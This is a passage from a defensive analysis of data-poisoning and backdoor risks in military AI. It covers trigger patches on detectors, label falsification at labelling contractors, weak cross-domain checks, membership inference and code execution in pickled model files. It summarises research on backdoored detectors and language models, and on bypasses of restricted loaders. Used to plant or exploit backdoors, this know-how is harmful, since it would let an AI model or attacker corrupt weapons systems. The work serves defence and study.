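| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |

Even these figures may overstate the attack's success. The detectors often mistook objects for trucks about as frequently in clean images as in patched ones, so they had partly learned the wrong labels and not the patch. Corrupting a fifth of the dataset achieved at most 10 percent, even though that fifth was up to 291 images, more than the 250 documents that corrupted every language model tested.

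In the field, a trigger also changes size and position from one frame to the next. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with a patch that was always in the top-left corner. When they moved the patch around the image, the attack succeeded only about 4 percent of the time on average. A patch that worked 87 percent of the time at its original size did worse at other sizes. To fix this, they trained with pictures of a real mug at many sizes, positions and viewing angles. An attacker who wanted a roof mark to work from different heights would need similar variety in the poisoned footage.

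Another label attack targets detectors for overhead images. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shift the boxes around objects so that the detector learns to report the wrong location when the trigger is present. The shifted boxes also include more background, which helps the detector learn the backdoor on objects only a few pixels wide.

Radar experiments often use MSTAR, a public US military collection of radar images of vehicles such as the T-72 tank. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten sites that each train on their own images and send only weight updates to a central server. Malicious sites hid a small bright reflection in their images as a trigger, which is hard to pick out because radar images are full of grainy noise called speckle. When these sites poisoned 10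 percent of their images and the server had no special defence, the attack succeeded 88.5 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 91 percent.

An attack on radar doesn't need a trigger. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) gave the background of MSTAR images a different noise pattern for each type of vehicle and left the vehicle itself unchanged. The classifier learned the backgrounds, scoring 99.86 percent on test images with the same alteration and 82.18 percent on clean ones.

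### Finding and removing the poison

Engineers can look for poisoned examples before training. Liezenga and colleagues built a filter from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs rebuilds an artificial patch badly, so the filter flags images where a small area has an unusually large error. On the military images, the filter scored a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 percent of the time. An existing patch-detection method reached 90 percent, but a general method for spotting defects in factory products did little better than guessing.

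Those tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. In a real attack, poisoned images would probably be much rarer. If 250 of 100,000 images were poisoned, a filter that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned images and almost 5,000 clean ones. Engineers could still discard everything it flagged, but they would lose some useful data. The filter would be less effective against a trigger that looks like an ordinary object, such as a hat. Checking labels doesn't reveal a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct.

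After training, engineers can examine activations, the values of the network's internal units for each image. Marked trucks and genuine background frames may carry the same label but tend to activate different units, so the poisoned images can form a separate cluster. Fine-pruning removes units that respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues point out that existing pruning methods suit image classifiers and would need considerable work to adapt to object detectors. On radar images, defences designed for photographs can mistake speckle for an attack. Hou and colleagues used a defence designed for speckle to cut an attack's success rate from 88.5 to 3.2 percent.

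TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, focused on finished models whose training data the user may never see. Its teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast but worked poorly on large models. They also tried trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour; it took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Reese and colleagues also report "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from honest data, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit these shortcuts too, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

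According to the TrojAI report, removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem because engineers can weaken a backdoor but can't be sure it is gone. Further training on clean data would do nothing in the simplified detector, because clean frames never change *v*. It does weaken real backdoors, but slowly. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor weaken over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. After Dunnett and colleagues retrained their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, their object-hiding attack still worked more than 40 percent of the time in most cases. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples would remove the cause, but engineers would first have to identify them.

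### How far do the results carry over to military data?

Military datasets are in some ways harder to poison. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* notes that inserting examples into a curated dataset may be difficult in practice. Poisoned examples are also easier to spot in a small dataset. The MSTAR training set that Hou and colleagues used has about 2,800 images, so 250 poisoned ones would be 9 percent of it, and a reviewer who looked at a few dozen images would probably see some. But labelled military data is scarce, and *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) warns that armed forces may therefore train on open datasets or adapt models that others have trained, either of which could contain a backdoor.

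Laboratory attackers also know more than real ones would. They usually choose the detector, control how much data to poison and can try again if the first patch fails. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear relation between patch size and success, and they doubt that an enemy could do the necessary trial and error unnoticed. Given the results with T-shirts, physical triggers are no longer the main obstacle for ordinary cameras. Dao, Doan and Wong have also combined physical objects with correct labels in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. Physical triggers for radar are less developed. Hou and colleagues added their bright reflection to the image files, and to reproduce it in the field, an enemy would need a reflector that looked much the same to the radar from every direction of approach.

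An unreliable backdoor could still do damage. When 30 percent or more of the images were poisoned, the lowest success rate in Liezenga's tests was about 17 percent, which the researchers say could cause problems in a military operation. An enemy would be unlikely to send a convoy past a drone on those odds, but painting a mark on a truck costs almost nothing, and an enemy that marked a hundred trucks might hide or disguise about 17 of them.

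## Who can alter the data and labels that military models learn from?

To poison a detector, an enemy needs access to its training data or the help of someone who has it. Many people have that access to military imagery, and many of them work for outside companies rather than the programme that builds the weapon.

### From the camera to the dataset

When the hypothetical drone films a truck, its onboard software compresses each frame and attaches the time and place. The video reaches the ground by radio during the flight or on a recorder that maintainers remove afterward, and the people who handle the recorder or run the ground station could replace or delete footage. An analyst then chooses which clips to keep. This also affects the model, because a detector can't learn to recognise a missile launcher if someone has thrown away every clip that shows one.

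The clips go into a repository, often on a commercial cloud. The repository's administrators can alter them. So can the engineers who write the programs that copy data in and out, the contractors who operate the platform and some of the cloud company's maintenance staff. Data engineers then cut the video into frames, resize them, remove near-duplicates and export a batch for labelling.

At the labelling company, a project manager turns the customer's requirements into written instructions. Software may draw provisional boxes around the vehicles. A labeller, who may work for a subcontractor, corrects the boxes or draws new ones, and a reviewer checks some of the results. An administrator of the labelling software can usually change any label. When the company returns the batch, engineers merge it with other datasets and divide the result into training and test images. Merging often requires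 converting one list of vehicle types into another, and one wrong entry in that conversion could relabel every launcher as a civilian truck.

Nearly all of these people change data as a normal part of their jobs. Investigators therefore can't treat an edit as suspicious in itself.

When developers add public images to military ones, outsiders can alter the training data too. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change the image there. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies, an attacker could often buy control of enough images for an attack for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60.

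### Shared repositories

Programmes increasingly draw on the same stores of data. One of the largest is the War Data Platform, which the department created in January 2026 by restructuring an older repository called Advana (short for "advancing analytics"). Advana began in the chief financial officer's organization as a way to combine records from incompatible business systems. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the new platform used more than 700 data sources by August 2026. By then, Accenture Federal Services had won a five-year contract worth up to $821 million to integrate the platform. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, wants a single repository that many applications and weapons systems can use.

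The services have also built their own data platforms, such as the Army's Vantage and the Navy's Jupiter. For image recognition, the more important shared resource is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video automatically. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has its own Maven portfolio. The Chief Digital and AI Office supports both the Maven Smart System, a related program for military users, and the War Data Platform.

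Suppose three programmes train models on the same labelled images of vehicles, one for a drone's detector, one for a missile's seeker and one for a tool that searches satellite pictures. Someone with write access to the dataset falsifies 500 labels. All three models learn from the false labels at their next training run, although nobody has broken into any of the systems. Comparing the models might not reveal the problem, because they could all make the same mistake. To repair the damage, each programme would have to find out which version of the dataset it had used and which later models it had built on the affected model.

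Sharing also has security advantages. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that without properly tagged and evaluated data, the Pentagon relies on poorly structured local datasets. Security staff can log and inspect changes more easily in one well-run repository than in twenty local copies.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) is the best public evidence on how well the department runs such a repository, and it found weaknesses. It examined Advana's connections to 387 non-financial systems. The office in charge had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of them. Twenty-nine privileged users could change the connections' settings or affect how Advana processed the data, and the access forms for 26 of them did not justify the privilege. Many forms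 lacked signatures, and 14 contractors' forms showed expiry dates that had passed, one of them in May 2019. Advana also had no general checks that incoming data was accurate and complete.

The department disputed some of this, replying that the forms were four years old and that it reviewed privileged users every month. It also argued that most connections were programs written by ordinary users, more than 10,000 of whom could manage interfaces, and that it couldn't practically review them all. Data stewards control access to more than 2,000 categories of data, and the auditors rated Advana's separation of duties and its limits on users' access as effective, so the figure doesn't mean that 10,000 people could rewrite any dataset. Still, a tester would not find a short list of people to investigate.

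The audit is only indirect evidence about weapons. Advana mainly held business, logistics and readiness data, not labelled images, and the auditors finished their work before the War Data Platform existed. The missing checks would have caught entries with the wrong format or an impossible value, but not a launcher labelled "civilian truck", because that label is a valid entry. The more worrying finding may be the disagreement over who should check the data. The DoD Inspector General held the platform's owner responsible, while the department said the owners of the source systems were responsible.

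In Manual 5000.103, the Department of War asks a weapon's cyber working group to consider shared infrastructure and enterprise services as part of the attack surface, and to evaluate the system's dependencies and trust relationships. For this to cover training data, the drone's group would have to recognise the dataset as a dependency, even though the drone never connects to the repository.

### The labelling companies

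The people who label military data can be far removed from the military, as in early work on Maven. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google, while a Maven contractor, had used crowd workers from a company called Figure Eight to label images for the project. The workers probably didn't know what their labels were for. This made it harder for them to sabotage the project, but it also meant the military knew little about who was labelling its data.

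NGA has since concentrated much of this work in one contract, called Sequoia. When it invited bids, NGA (2024) described Sequoia as its largest data labelling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. The agency awarded it in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). GovCon Wire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* reports that the work extends to Defense Department and intelligence programmes, including Maven. The government can vet one contractor more thoroughly than an anonymous crowd, but a dishonest employee, or an intruder in the contractor's labelling software, could affect several programmes at once.

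Labelling companies can also be careless with their clients' material. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest, had left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in openly accessible Google Docs. Some of the files could also be edited (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Scale has also worked for the Defense Department, but the reported files came from commercial projects.

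The ability to edit a labelling company's documents is especially dangerous if those documents include the labelling instructions. If an intruder added an instruction to mark a certain launcher as a civilian truck, honest labellers would follow it, and honest reviewers working from the same document would approve the results.

### How many false labels survive?

Double-checking limits the damage that one dishonest labeller can do, but the way the company hands out images can matter more. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, and 500 of them show a mobile missile launcher. One labeller handles 5 percent of the images and marks every launcher as a civilian truck. Reviewers check a random share *q* of the labels, and they catch a fraction *c* of the false labels they look at. If the labeller enters *f* false labels, the average number that survive is

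*f*(1 − *qc*)

If reviewers check 20 percent of the labels and catch 90 percent of the false ones they see, *qc* is 0.18, so 82 percent of the false labels remain. The table compares two ways of assigning the images, with the labeller handling 5,000 in each.

| Launcher images given to the labeller | False labels left with no checks | With 20% checked | With all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, a random 5 percent | 25 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
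| All 500 | 500 | 410 | 50 |

With random assignment, about 20 false labels remain, and the 475 launcher images that went to other people would probably outweigh them. If one person gets all the launcher images, 410 of the 500 labels are wrong and the detector will probably learn to label launchers as civilian trucks. One person could easily be assigned them all by accident. The company might send unusual vehicles to its one specialist, or all 500 images might come from a few flights that the company handed out as a single batch.

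Reviewers can also use the errors they catch to identify a bad labeller. If one person labelled all 500 launchers, reviewers who checked 20 percent would correct about 90 of that person's launcher labels, which a company that counts errors by labeller should notice. With random assignment, they would correct only four or five. If honest labellers get 3 percent of their labels wrong, reviewers would correct about 27 of the 1,000 labels they check from each person anyway, so a few more would not stand out.

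A company could instead have three people label each image independently and take the majority answer. The false label would then win only if at least one of the two honest labellers made the same mistake. Even if every honest mistake matched the false label, only about 6 percent of the launcher images, or 30 of the 500, would be mislabelled. This is better than a single full check in the example, but it triples the labelling work.

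These calculations assume that reviewers judge the images independently, and a false instruction breaks that assumption. In the formula, *c* then falls to zero and all 500 false labels remain, no matter how many labels the reviewers check.

Machine-made labels can weaken the checks in a similar way. If the model that draws the provisional boxes has learned to miss launchers, a labeller has to notice a vehicle with no box around it. A person who spends all day approving mostly correct boxes may overlook it, and so may a reviewer who sees the same boxes. To guard against this, a company can have people label a random sample of images from scratch and compare their labels with the machine's. The sample needs plenty of rare vehicles, since 1,000 random images from this dataset would show only about five launchers.

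### Access through cloud maintenance

Some people with access to the data are not on any programme's staff list. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To work around this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts," US citizens with security clearances who supervised the engineers and carried out their instructions.

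The escorts often lacked the skill to judge the work. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script with a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh," escorts "would have no idea." Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the concept, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the department, but senior officials said they hadn't known about it. ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers.

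ProPublica exposed a risk but no known sabotage, and whether any of these systems held training data for weapons has not been made public. But someone with the same kind of access could poison training data. A maintenance command with enough privileges could change a stored label without going through the labelling software, so the change would not appear in that software's edit history.

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, and he later ordered an investigation and an outside audit. The department's new rules, issued in September, still allowed engineers from some foreign countries. ProPublica reported that the rules limited cloud work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to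 be technically qualified in the systems they gave access to. Cloud companies must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin and the commands they ran.

In December 2025 a new law barred people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as covering citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes it as covering people physically located there. Only the first reading would bar a Chinese citizen who works in Europe. The department did not respond when ProPublica asked that December about the status of the investigation and the audit.

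### What a signature proves

The joint guidance of May 2025 relies heavily on hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically make a different file with the same value. To sign a dataset, a supplier processes the dataset's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. A provenance record shows where each item came from and what has happened to it since.

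The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The signed data and revisions should go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. For example, an engineer who permanently crops a frame would save the result as a new entry and document the change. Engineers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

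A system like this would make it hard for an administrator or a cloud engineer to alter a stored label unnoticed, because the label would no longer match its signature. It would not stop the dishonest labeller in the example, who could sign "civilian truck" with a valid key, or someone who signed a false label with a stolen key. The signature would prove only that the label came from the holder of that key and that nobody had changed it since.

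NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, newer joint guidance that the NSA co-signed in March 2026, includes a similar warning. Hashes and signatures only check that data matches its source, so they miss changes made before publication.

Provenance records are still very useful once investigators suspect a labeller. Investigators could use them to find all 5,000 images the labeller handled, have other people relabel those images and identify every model trained on them. Without the records, they might have to relabel all 100,000 images. Access logs could help them tell whether the labeller made the changes or someone else used the account.

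Some of the other advice is less convincing. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but extra clean data did little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. The agencies also treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a gradual change as a sign of drift, in which incoming data slowly diverges from the training data. A backdoored model might show neither change until its trigger appears.

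In the 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend quarantining and testing outside data before use. They also suggest training several models on different datasets and investigating when their outputs differ. This comparison works best when the datasets have separate origins, which becomes less likely as programmes draw on the same repositories and labelling contracts.

Section 1512 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 also requires the department to write a security policy that covers all its AI systems and addresses data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 calls for security requirements that the department can use when it buys AI.

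### Has anyone poisoned a US military dataset?

No case of poisoned training data in a military model is publicly known. The 2026 guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but this refers to AI in general. The claim appears to rest on the May 2025 guidance, which explains how such attacks work without naming a victim.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because the department might classify an attack it discovered or might not discover one.

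## What gets through when training data moves between classification levels?

Much of the imagery used to train military models sits on unclassified networks, while many of the systems that use those models run on classified ones. Poisoned data usually has to move between them through a cross-domain solution, a controlled device or service that transfers data between networks of different classification. The checks there are strict, but they are meant to stop malicious code and leaked secrets, not normal photographs with false labels.

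### Why models cross networks

The department keeps its data on isolated networks. CSIAC names the main ones as NIPRNet for unclassified material, SIPRNet for secret and JWICS for top secret. Models are easier to build on unclassified systems, where engineers can use commercial images, public software and labellers without clearances. During the Covid-19 pandemic, analysts working from home labelled imagery on unclassified systems, and USGIF's *Geospatial Intelligence & AI/ML Progress During a Pandemic* credits this work with improving computer vision models "across the board."

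Engineers might therefore use commercial images on an unclassified network to train the hypothetical drone's detector to recognise vehicles, then move it to a secret network and fine-tune it on the drone's own footage. NGA has made this kind of move a priority for its Unclassified Data Lake, a shared store of imagery where government, companies and universities build models.

Similarly, developers train language models mostly on public text, and the department then runs them on classified networks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to do this, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). By September it was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

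Until this year, these models could process classified documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan, first reported by MIT Technology Review, to train copies of the models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon intended to try the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery.

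### An upward transfer, step by step

Suppose the drone programme wants to send 100,000 labelled images up to the secret network. Someone has marked the roofs of 250 trucks in them and deleted the boxes around those trucks. A typical transfer has six steps, though the order and the rules vary:

| Step | What it can catch | Why the poisoned images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Damaged files, impossible image sizes, boxes outside the picture, vehicle types not on the permitted list | Every file is correctly formed, and an image may have no boxes |
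| Malware scan | Known malicious code and suspicious program fragments | The images contain no code |
| Content filter | Forbidden words, classification markings, banned file types, hidden attachments | A mark on a roof is ordinary picture content |
| Rebuilding | Anything hidden in the file outside the picture itself | The new file shows the same truck and mark |
| One-way link | Data trying to flow back down | The attack needs nothing to flow back |
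| Human review | The wrong batch, or material nobody approved for transfer | The reviewer sees a sample and may not know what the labels should be |

Rebuilding an image means decoding it into pixels and writing those pixels to a new file. It is a strong defence against malicious code because it doesn't depend on recognising the code. The one-way link is usually a data diode, hardware that can physically carry signals in only one direction. Spyware that got through the earlier steps could not use that link to send secrets back. A backdoor in a detector can work without sending anything, because it takes effect when the drone flies over a marked truck.

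A format check could be extended to hold back a batch in which far fewer trucks than usual have bounding boxes, but 250 altered trucks among tens of thousands would make too small a difference to notice. To recognise a missing box, the filter would need to detect the truck in the picture, which is the task the detector is being trained to do.

Nextgov's opinion piece *Bridging the gap* (2025) lists "safely training AI models with untrusted data" among the problems that cross-domain solutions can help overcome. That is fair if "safely" means without infecting the classified network, but the resulting model may still be unsafe to use.

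Engineers can still look for poisoned data with the methods described earlier, such as a filter that flags artificial patches. Such a filter is better placed in a quarantine area on the classified side, where engineers can update it as attacks change. If it were inside the cross-domain solution, each update would need new security testing.

If the data's supplier signed the original images, rebuilding them during the transfer also changes their hashes, so they no longer match the signatures. Engineers on the secret network then can't tell a rebuilt image from one that somebody altered on the way. One remedy is for the transfer service to check the supplier's signature before rebuilding each image, then sign a record of the old and new hashes. Everything bound for the secret network should pass through this service, so it is a good place to start a provenance record.

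### The rules

The main policy is Department of Defense Instruction 8540.01, *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), last changed in August 2017. It requires programmes to choose from a list of approved cross-domain solutions unless none meets the need, and to use a shared, centrally run service where possible. It also requires an authorizing official to approve the operation of the system that contains the cross-domain solution, and a department-level risk committee to decide whether information may flow between the two networks.

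The 2017 version still seems to be in force. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* records no replacement between early 2024 and April 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets technical requirements, called "Raise the Bar," for every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and for those sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The newest publicly identifiable version is 4.1, dated July 2022. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a department briefing by Adam (2024), cites that version but also says that the NSA updates the requirements every year, so a later one may well apply now. The NSA keeps the text on a restricted government network, so outsiders can't check whether it has rules for training data or model files.

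According to Adam's briefing, a government-certified laboratory tests each new or modified solution, and further tests follow at the site where it will run. Building a new product takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so modifying an existing one is usually cheaper and faster. A programme with an unusual file format therefore has good reason to convert its data to a format that an approved filter already accepts.

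### Large datasets and weight files

Until recently, staff made many transfers by hand, burning files to a disc on one network and carrying it to another. Electronic Design describes a version in which a subject expert attests that none of the information is classified. Staff then encrypt the data and lock the disc so that nobody can add to it.

Human review works for a few reports but not for a training set. NGA's data lake held nearly 200 terabytes of licensed imagery, including 1.4 million images (NGA, 2025). Looking at each image for five seconds would take one person about 1,940 hours, roughly a working year. If 250 of the images were poisoned and the reviewer checked a random 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image would be about 16 percent. Sending 200 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take more than 18 days, not counting filtering.

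Automated services are replacing the discs. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, announced approval to use an Amazon service that moves data between its unclassified and classified software factories. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) presents the service as a faster alternative to burning CDs. Faster transfers help honest engineers, but they also leave less time to notice a bad batch of data.

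Filters built for documents also work poorly on imagery in other ways. They often strip metadata because it can contain hidden secrets or malicious code, but a satellite image may be useless for training without its location, time and sensor settings. Filters that search for forbidden words also can't check what a picture shows.

A weight file is even harder to check. It consists mostly of numbers, with a short description of how they are arranged. A filter can check that the file has the right number of weights and that each is a valid number, and it can refuse file types that can carry executable code (the next section covers malicious code in model files). None of these checks would reveal a backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, because a backdoored model's weights are valid numbers too. Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, advertises methods in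 its *Tech Talk* for bringing two common types of weight file into classified networks, so there is evidently demand.

### Does rebuilding an image remove a trigger?

Rebuilding can remove a trigger if the new file is compressed. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, using larger steps for fine patterns because people hardly notice when those disappear.

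Suppose an attacker adds a fine checkerboard to a greyscale image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, making alternate pixels 7 levels brighter and 7 levels darker. In an otherwise plain block, the strongest component of this pattern has a strength of about 6.57 × 7 = 46. JPEG compression rounds each component to the nearest multiple of a step size. The example table published with the JPEG standard uses a step of 99 for this component, so 46 rounds to zero. The other components also round to zero, and the checkerboard disappears. At a common high-quality setting, the step is 20, so 46 rounds to 40 and most of the checkerboard survives.

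By contrast, if a painted roof mark fills a whole block and makes it evenly 50 levels brighter, rounding with the first table changes the block's brightness by at most one level. The white corner square from the *BadNets* experiments would blur slightly but remain obvious. Compression keeps what people can see, and a physical trigger has to be visible to a camera. Stronger compression might blur away a small mark, but it would also damage the vehicles, which may be only a few pixels wide in overhead images.

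Even when compression removes the trigger, the false labels remain. The detector would then learn from 250 ordinary trucks without boxes, but thousands of correctly labelled trucks would probably outweigh them. An attacker who knew the compression setting, however, could choose a pattern that survives it.

### Bringing a trained model back down

A model trained on classified data may reveal some of that data if it leaves the classified network. Engineers might want to return an improved detector to a contractor's unclassified network, share it with an ally or install it on a drone that an enemy could capture.

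Moving data to a lower classification level normally requires human review. LLNL, the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, requires trained classification reviewers to inspect and approve files before they move from its secure network to its open one. A reviewer can find a secret by reading a report, but not by reading a model's millions of weights. The cautious rule is to classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive data used to train the model, although this could prevent the people who need them from using them.

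A language model can memorise and repeat passages from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data, including names and contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. The experiment is old and used a small model, but it shows why a model trained on intelligence reports can't be treated as unclassified just because it isn't a document.

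Information can also leak when no one moves data to a lower classification level. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Defense Department could give people information they aren't cleared to see, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

The drone's detector outputs only boxes and vehicle types, so it can't reproduce a report, but it may still reveal whether a particular image was in its training data. An attack called membership inference can detect this because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it learned from. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien, Nasr and colleagues trained many models with and without a given image, then judged which group the target model resembled. On a standard set of small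 photographs, the attack identified 8.4 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the others.

At those rates, the attack's usefulness depends on how much the attacker already knows about which images were likely used in training. If 100 of 10,000 candidate images were in the training set, the attack would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 10. If 5,000 were in the set, it would correctly flag 420 and wrongly flag 5.

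The attacker needs the candidate images, so an enemy couldn't use this method to discover unknown US satellite pictures. But if the enemy suspected that a spy had passed photographs of a new launcher to the United States, it could use its originals and a captured detector to test whether the photographs were used in training. A few confident matches might be enough for it to start looking for the spy.

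Differential privacy, a way of training with carefully measured random noise, limits this kind of leak. A training method *M* has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set of possible models *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding or removing one photograph can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. But military secrets are often facts that many photographs share. For 500 photographs of the same launcher, the limit rises to *e*^500, which is too large to offer any practical protection. The detector is supposed to learn what the launcher looks like, so no privacy method can hide that without making the detector worse at recognizing it.

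An enemy can learn some things from a detector without statistical analysis. If the detector's list of vehicle types separates two versions of a launcher, the enemy learns that US analysts can probably tell them apart. This resembles classification by compilation, in which individually unclassified items reveal something classified when combined. A model could raise the same problem even if all its training images were commercial, because the choice of images and labels might show which sites and weapons analysts care about.

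In October 2026 the department ordered a small trial of AI tools for classifying its information, to begin within six months. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a concern that faster declassification could make it easier for an adversary to piece secrets together. The same concern applies to models, because a reviewer who approves each of three detectors separately may not consider what an adversary could learn by comparing them.

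### What testers are asked to identify

The operational test office, DOT&E (2018), asked programmes to state in their test plans whether a system had "specialized components such as cross-domain solutions" or industrial control systems. The February 2025 cyber guidebook also treats cross-domain solutions as specialized components to identify when scoping a test. Identifying them early gives planners time to find testers who know the equipment.

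This works for a cross-domain solution built into a weapon. Adam says the department installs them in aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and satellites, among other places, and the drone might have one between its secret mission computer and an unclassified radio. But the service that carried the drone's training images up to the secret network is not a component of the drone, so a programme could describe every specialized component on board without mentioning that service.

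## How can stored model files and model registries be attacked?

Once engineers have trained the drone's detector, they save it as a file and put it in a model registry. Without poisoning any footage, an attacker who can write to the registry, or to a public site where engineers download models, can add code that runs when a computer loads the file, alter the model's weights or calculations, or change the registry's records so that the wrong model is marked as approved.

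### From the registry to the drone

A detector needs its weights, a computation graph (the sequence of calculations that uses the weights), and a configuration file with settings such as the image size and the names of the vehicle types. A registry stores all of these for each version, along with a link to the training run that produced it.

MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine-learning projects, includes a typical model registry. Each new version of a model gets the next version number. Engineers can tag a version, for example as awaiting checks or approved, and can create an alias, a movable name such as "champion" that points to one version.

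Suppose the drone's update system always requests the version of the detector with the alias "champion". The registry finds that the alias points to version 12 and supplies those files, which are then sent to the drones. An engineer can release version 13 just by moving the alias, so anyone with permission to move it can choose which model the whole fleet runs.

The update system may not check what it receives. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this problem in KServe, a platform that runs models on servers. KServe usually downloads a model at start-up from a storage address whose contents can change, and it accepts whatever files arrive. The software that runs the model normally comes in a container image, a package that the platform can identify by its hash and whose signature it can check before starting it. A server can therefore check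 this software and still load an unchecked model.

### Code that runs on loading

Developers save many models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The instructions can import a function from a library on the computer and call it with values from the file. This helps developers rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run a command on the computer that loads the file.

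The command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model, before the model has processed any images. In the drone programme, the command would probably run first on an engineer's workstation or a test server. If that computer holds a password for the registry, the attacker could then change other models.

Two common methods reduce this risk. The safetensors format stores only blocks of numbers and a short description of their names, types and shapes, so the file has no instructions to run. Restricted loading keeps the pickle format but allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, now loads files this way by default.

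Restricted loading can also reject harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. YOLO is the family of detectors that Liezenga and colleagues trained on military vehicles. An engineer who can't load a detector may turn the restriction off, so testers need to check which setting a programme uses. Even when the restriction is on, it isn't complete protection. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) presents a way around PyTorch's version.

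Avoiding pickle doesn't always prevent a model file from running an attacker's code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined Keras and Skops, two libraries that describe models in JSON, a text format, and are advertised as loading models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run such code. Four arose because the libraries used text in the file to decide which functions to call.

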